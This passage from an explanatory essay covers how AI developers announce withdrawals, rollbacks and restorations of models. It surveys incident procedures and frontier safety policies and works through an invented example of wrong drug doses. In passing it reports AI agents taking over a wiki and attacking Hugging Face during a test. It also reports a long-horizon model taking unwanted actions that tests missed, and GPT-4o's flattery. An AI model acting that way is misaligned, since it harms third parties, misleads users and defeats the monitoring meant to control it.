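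The experiments on stealing thunder, or disclosing one's own failure before others do, don't remove the temptation to fix a model quietly. In those experiments the failure came out either way, whereas a quiet fix may stay secret for good. Meanwhile, users face the usual harms of an undisclosed change.

The developer's private threshold for withdrawing a model can also be too high, because the developer bears much of the loss from a withdrawal, while strangers may suffer most of the harm if it does nothing. If the developer would bear only 5 of the 20 units of loss in the opening example, it would wait until the probability of danger passed 20 percent, instead of 5 percent. An official who can order a withdrawal has the opposite bias, because the developer and its customers bear the losses from a false alarm, while the official would take some of the blame for a disaster. Each side therefore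 has a reason to distrust the other's threshold, which is another argument for writing one down before anybody needs it.

The most direct way to discourage quiet fixes is to make them more likely to be discovered. Fewer developers will expect to get away with silence if outsiders can compare model versions, employees can safely report concealment, or the law requires a report to a regulator. Harsher penalties for concealment would also deter developers, but only if the chance of discovery is more than negligible.

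Customers can also penalise suppliers less for being open about withdrawals. An AI supplier that has announced none may have safe models, poor monitoring or a habit of keeping quiet. A business choosing between two suppliers would do better to ask both for a dated list of their interventions, the reason for each and what they found afterwards, than to favour the one that has announced no withdrawals. A supplier with three false alarms and two real faults on its list may be a safer choice than one whose list is empty.

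If developers email everyone about every small repair, users may start to ignore the messages. Developers can instead list minor fixes in a public log and send direct notices only when a fault has affected someone's results, safety or access. Outsiders could still check the log for fixes that the developer wrongly classed as minor.

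## How can a developer run the communication from detection to restoration?

In an emergency, a developer has no time to work out who writes the notice, who approves it and when the next one is due. Several existing procedures can help a developer settle these questions beforehand, though each covers only part of the job.

### Procedures to borrow from

O'Brien and colleagues divide the response to an incident into four stages. During preparation, the developer forms a response team that includes engineers, lawyers and communications staff, and agrees with important customers on what they will use if the model goes down. During monitoring and analysis, staff separate real alarms from false ones and escalate the serious ones. During execution, they contain the harm and immediately alert government agencies and any companies whose models may have the same problem. During recovery and follow-up,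 they repair the model, decide whether to bring it back and review what went wrong.

Neither the stages nor the scenarios make clear when a developer should notify customers. O'Brien and colleagues list these notices under execution in their summary but under recovery in their detailed instructions. They also focus mostly on customers who lose a service, and much less on people who have already acted on a bad answer.

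An informal proposal from August 2026, whose author asked for criticism, gives a timetable for the first 72 hours after a model shows a dangerous new ability. Staff spend the first six hours saving logs and recording which version was running, before anyone settles on an explanation. Outside experts then check the evidence, officials decide on the second day what to do, and the public learns of the danger on the third. Saving the evidence first is good advice, but the timetable suits a secret danger that publicity could make worse. It is too slow when people need an immediate warning, such as when they are about to take a wrong dose of medicine.

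After an outage, many software companies, including Google, write a blameless postmortem. The reviewers assume that their colleagues acted sensibly on what they knew, and look for whatever made the mistake easy, such as a missing test. Engineers who don't fear punishment are more likely to admit what they did. But the method can protect a manager who ignored a warning, so the review should record each important decision and the role of the person who made it, even if it leaves out names. The public version also has to say that the company accepts responsibility, which can go unsaid in an internal review.

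For general guidance, O'Brien and colleagues refer developers to a guide on computer security incidents by NIST, the US standards agency. The guide's 2012 edition advises organisations to keep a current statement of the incident's status, so that everyone who speaks to the press gives the same account. That advice could have helped Google in 2024, when its executives described Gemini's failure in several different ways. The guide covers break-ins and similar attacks, though, so a developer would have to work out for itself how to warn people about a model's bad answers.

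### What developers have promised

Tech Policy Press (December 2024) found that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all lacked clear, detailed plans for incidents after a model's release. A year later, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve developers and identified nine common elements. Nine of the twelve had set conditions for halting a planned deployment, but telling the public about a withdrawal was not a common element.

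The 2026 policies cover incidents in more detail, but they mostly concern reports to authorities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to investigating the root cause of an incident, reporting it where the law requires, and considering whether any other outreach is "advisable". OpenAI may also conduct a retrospective "if needed". The section on incidents contains no promise to tell users about a withdrawal.

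Anthropic makes firmer promises about disclosing redactions than about when it will tell the public of a problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and acknowledge each redaction, and the company aims to give a brief reason for each. The reports must also cover noteworthy changes to its safeguards, so a report might mention a withdrawal months after it happened. If Anthropic confirms an employee's report of a policy violation that creates a material safety risk, it must tell its board but only "may" tell the public.

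Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) briefly describes incident response and reporting as a source of lessons for assessing risk. According to ConductAtlas's summary, the company makes a qualified commitment to inform government authorities if a model poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the updated framework's new governance section thin and its external accountability limited.

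These policies concern severe or catastrophic risks. OpenAI's policy, for instance, covers the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in one incident. Even a firm promise in such a policy probably wouldn't have applied to GPT-4o's flattery or Gemini's images.

On September 5, 2026, OpenAI acknowledged the DseWiki incident and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Eleven days later it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing unwanted model behaviour, along with six reports from the previous six months.

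The framework addresses a gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts did not fit neatly into any incident category in the EU's code of practice. But according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026), the new process starts with staff reporting problems internally. The public therefore still depends on what the company chooses to disclose. And because the framework is about misaligned models, it might not cover a jailbreak or an update with bad data.

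A useful promise could be short. For example, a developer could promise to tell users within an hour of withdrawing, pausing or rolling back a model for safety reasons, and to explain the reasons within a day or say why it can't.

### Settling the procedure in advance

A developer should publish its threshold for withdrawing a model, its time limits for the first notice, and the order in which it will contact people. Its lawyers may object that attackers will study the triggers and that plaintiffs will quote any deadline it misses. The developer can describe the kind of evidence that triggers a withdrawal without revealing how it monitors for that evidence. The legal risk is harder to avoid, and is a reason to promise a notice within an hour only for faults that could injure someone.

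Somebody also needs the authority to act. O'Brien and colleagues mention Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on the line can pull to stop production, and Amazon's version, which lets customer service staff withdraw a product after reports of defects. A developer could similarly let anyone on the safety shift roll back the latest update, but allow only one named executive to restore it. A nervous employee might act on a false alarm. That risk is tolerable for a rollback, because users keep a working model, but a full withdrawal should need a second person's agreement unless lives are at risk.

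The plan should name a post and a deputy, because a team can be dissolved. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. A response plan that told staff only to call Preparedness would then have been out of date.

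One group should repair the model while another writes to users, because people who do both will neglect one. However, the writers may not understand the fault. At Cruise, colleagues who knew about the dragging had not told the staff who briefed officials. Both groups therefore need a shared record that separates what staff have observed from what they suspect. The writers should state only the observations as fact, and an engineer should check each notice. Preparation can also speed up the repair. O'Brien and colleagues cite Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who said preparation had helped to minimise red tape when the company fixed Bing's chatbot in 2023.

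Every notice should give the time of the next one. An update without news is still worth posting, though engineers may complain that it wastes effort, because it might take a writer ten minutes and it saves users from checking the page all afternoon. The gaps between notices can grow longer once users have nothing new to do.

Each notice should also list what the developer is withholding, why, and when it will reconsider. Anthropic already does something similar for redactions in its risk reports. If a security team fears that the list will show attackers what to look for, the developer can keep the entries general. An entry such as "prompts that still work" reveals little that the withdrawal didn't.

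The developer should announce its conditions for restoration before it knows whether the repair meets them. Otherwise it will be tempted to choose conditions that the repair already meets. If the cause differs from what engineers first thought, the developer can change the conditions publicly and explain why. O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for restoring any model that could cause a catastrophe, and they warn that contracts guaranteeing a minimum uptime could push a company to restore one too soon. They suggest exempting such cases from the guarantees. Customers will dislike losing compensation just when they need it, so the developer could offer a fixed refund, which doesn't increase the pressure to restore the model with each extra day.

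Outside review is probably the slowest step, and METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed that it is much less useful when the company controls its scope. Anthropic's policy states that reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, and gives them 30 days to comment on a risk report. A month is a long time for a hospital to go without a model it relies on. The developer should therefore sign a contract with a reviewer before an emergency, and let the review delay only the model's full return, never a warning.

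### An invented example: wrong drug doses

Suppose people have 5 million medical conversations a day with an AI assistant. On Monday, March 1, its developer releases an update that gives a wrong drug dose in 0.2 percent of them, or about 10,000 a day (417 an hour). All details in this example are invented.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Wrong doses so far |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 08:00 | The update goes live | 0 |
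| Monday 16:10 | A user reports a wrong dose through the feedback form | 3,400 |
| Tuesday 13:20 | Staff read the report and reproduce the fault | 12,200 |
| Tuesday 14:00 | They finish rolling back the update | 12,500 |

**One hour after detection**, the developer puts this at the top of the app and on its website:

> Ask a pharmacist or doctor to check any medicine dose that our assistant has given you since 08:00 UTC on Monday. Some of these doses are wrong and could cause serious harm. If someone has already taken one, call a poison centre or doctor now. Do not stop taking a prescribed medicine; follow the label. We went back to the previous version at 14:00 UTC today. We don't know why this happened or how many answers were wrong. We will post the next update at 19:20 UTC.

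The instruction comes first because a phone may show only the first line. The sentence about prescribed medicines is there because a frightened reader might skip insulin or a heart drug, which could be more dangerous than the assistant's answer. The developer dates the danger period from when the update went live because it knows that time for certain and has not yet found the first wrong answer.

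This warning will alarm many people who got correct answers. If one in 100 of the period's 6.25 million medical conversations led to a call, poison centres and doctors would receive 62,500 calls. The developer should telephone the poison centres before it sends the warning, even if it can give them only ten minutes' notice. Waiting for an exact list of affected users would avoid most of the unnecessary calls, but some people would take another wrong dose in the meantime.

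The developer separately sends the version name and times to businesses that offer the assistant to their own customers.

**Six hours after detection**, the developer knows a little more:

> Pharmacists have checked a random sample of 5,000 medical conversations from the 30 hours the faulty version was running. Ten contained a wrong dose. We therefore estimate that between 6,000 and 23,000 people had conversations containing a wrong dose. All ten doses were for children and were too high. Adult doses may be wrong too, so please keep having every dose checked. We are still looking for the cause. We will post the next update at 13:20 UTC tomorrow.

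Twenty pharmacists, each spending a minute per conversation, could check the sample in just over four hours. Ten errors in 5,000 is 0.2 percent, but the range reflects that the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.37 percent. The notice gives the number of conversations because "0.2 percent" sounds harmless.

The developer is right not to tell adults they are safe. Even if a quarter of the wrong doses were for adults, a sample of ten would contain only children's doses about 6 percent of the time.

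**One day after detection**, the engineers have found the cause:

> We made a mistake, and we are sorry. Monday's update gave our assistant a new table of children's medicines. Some entries showed the amount for a whole day, and the assistant presented it as a single dose, which could be up to four times too much. We have now searched every medical conversation from those 30 hours and found about 12,500 with a wrong dose. We are writing to everyone we can identify. If you asked about a child's medicine and have not heard from us, please still have the dose checked. So far 41 people have told us that a child took a wrong dose, and three children needed hospital treatment. We will explain by March 9 why our tests missed this.

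The developer can narrow the warning to children because it has now found a cause that explains the errors and has searched every conversation instead of a sample. It also apologises for a specific mistake, which it could only have guessed at a day earlier. Parents who read that children have needed treatment are more likely to check, though a lawyer would probably want to delete the mention of injuries. The words "have told us" make clear that there may be other cases.

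**One week after detection**, the developer publishes a postmortem with this summary:

> A user reported the fault at 16:10 on Monday. Nobody read the report for 21 hours, and about 9,000 of the wrong doses came after the user sent it. Reports about medicines now go straight to staff on duty. Our launch test had only 500 medicine questions and found no errors. We did not ask a pharmacist to check the new table. Our rules did not require that check then, but they do now. We will not restore the update until it has answered 300,000 test questions without a wrong dose and an outside reviewer has repeated the test. We are withholding the name of the table's supplier until March 23, while the supplier warns its other customers.

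The 9,000 figure is the most damaging and most useful in the report, because it shows that reading one complaint sooner would have prevented most of the wrong answers. The summary identifies two gaps in the process without blaming any individual, and other developers can look for the same gaps in their own processes.

The launch test was too small. At an error rate of 0.2 percent, a 500-question test has a 37 percent chance of finding no errors, and the developer would have needed about 1,500 questions to reduce that chance to 5 percent. The developer can reasonably withhold the supplier's name for two weeks, because other products may use the same table and their makers need time to fix them.

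### Announcing a partial return

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI brought back a paused model in stages, though only its own staff used it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the model could work alone for very long periods, and that during a limited internal trial it took unwanted actions that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, and restored limited access.

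The company said that access was still limited and monitored. It gave examples of misbehaviour that the new safeguards had missed, all of which it judged minor. It also acknowledged that it had deliberately made the first safeguards cautious and was still reducing unnecessary interruptions. These admissions make the account more believable than a claim that everything now worked would have been.

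OpenAI gave less information about restoring access. It gave no date for the pause or the restoration, did not say how many employees had access again, and set no condition for expanding it. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, but OpenAI did not say how many more. It published the post on July 20, several weeks after restoring access. That delay may be acceptable for an internal model, but it would not be for a public product. In its later post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI did say that a pause in some of its training had lasted two weeks.

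OpenAI also wrote on July 20 that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since the model's return. The same day, it found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Both can be true, because the assurance was about internal use of one model and the attack happened during a test. But anyone who read the two announcements a day apart would have wondered what the assurance covered. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) could cause a different misunderstanding. Its headline omits the word "internal", so a customer might think that a public product had been withdrawn.

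**One month after detection**, the developer in the invented example could avoid these problems with this restoration notice:

> From today, April 2, one in 20 medical conversations will use the repaired version of the update we withdrew on March 2. The rest will use the older version. A label will show which version you have, and you can switch back to the older one at any time. The repaired version answered 300,000 test questions without a wrong dose, and our outside reviewer got the same result. Rare errors are still possible, so please check any dose with a pharmacist. If we confirm two wrong doses with the same cause, we will withdraw the update again. On April 16 we will publish the results and say whether more people will get the update.

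The first two sentences tell readers who is getting the update. If the repair failed completely, the assistant would give about 500 wrong doses a day instead of 10,000. Some users will still object to being part of a test. The developer could ask for volunteers instead, but they may ask different questions from worried parents at midnight, so a trial with volunteers alone could miss the fault again.

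The warning about rare errors matters because a perfect score on 300,000 questions shows only that the error rate is below about 1 in 100,000, with 95 percent confidence. At 5 million conversations a day, that could still mean up to 50 wrong doses daily. The developer should give the older version the same test and publish its score. If the older version makes more mistakes than the repaired one, keeping people on it longer would not be the cautious choice.
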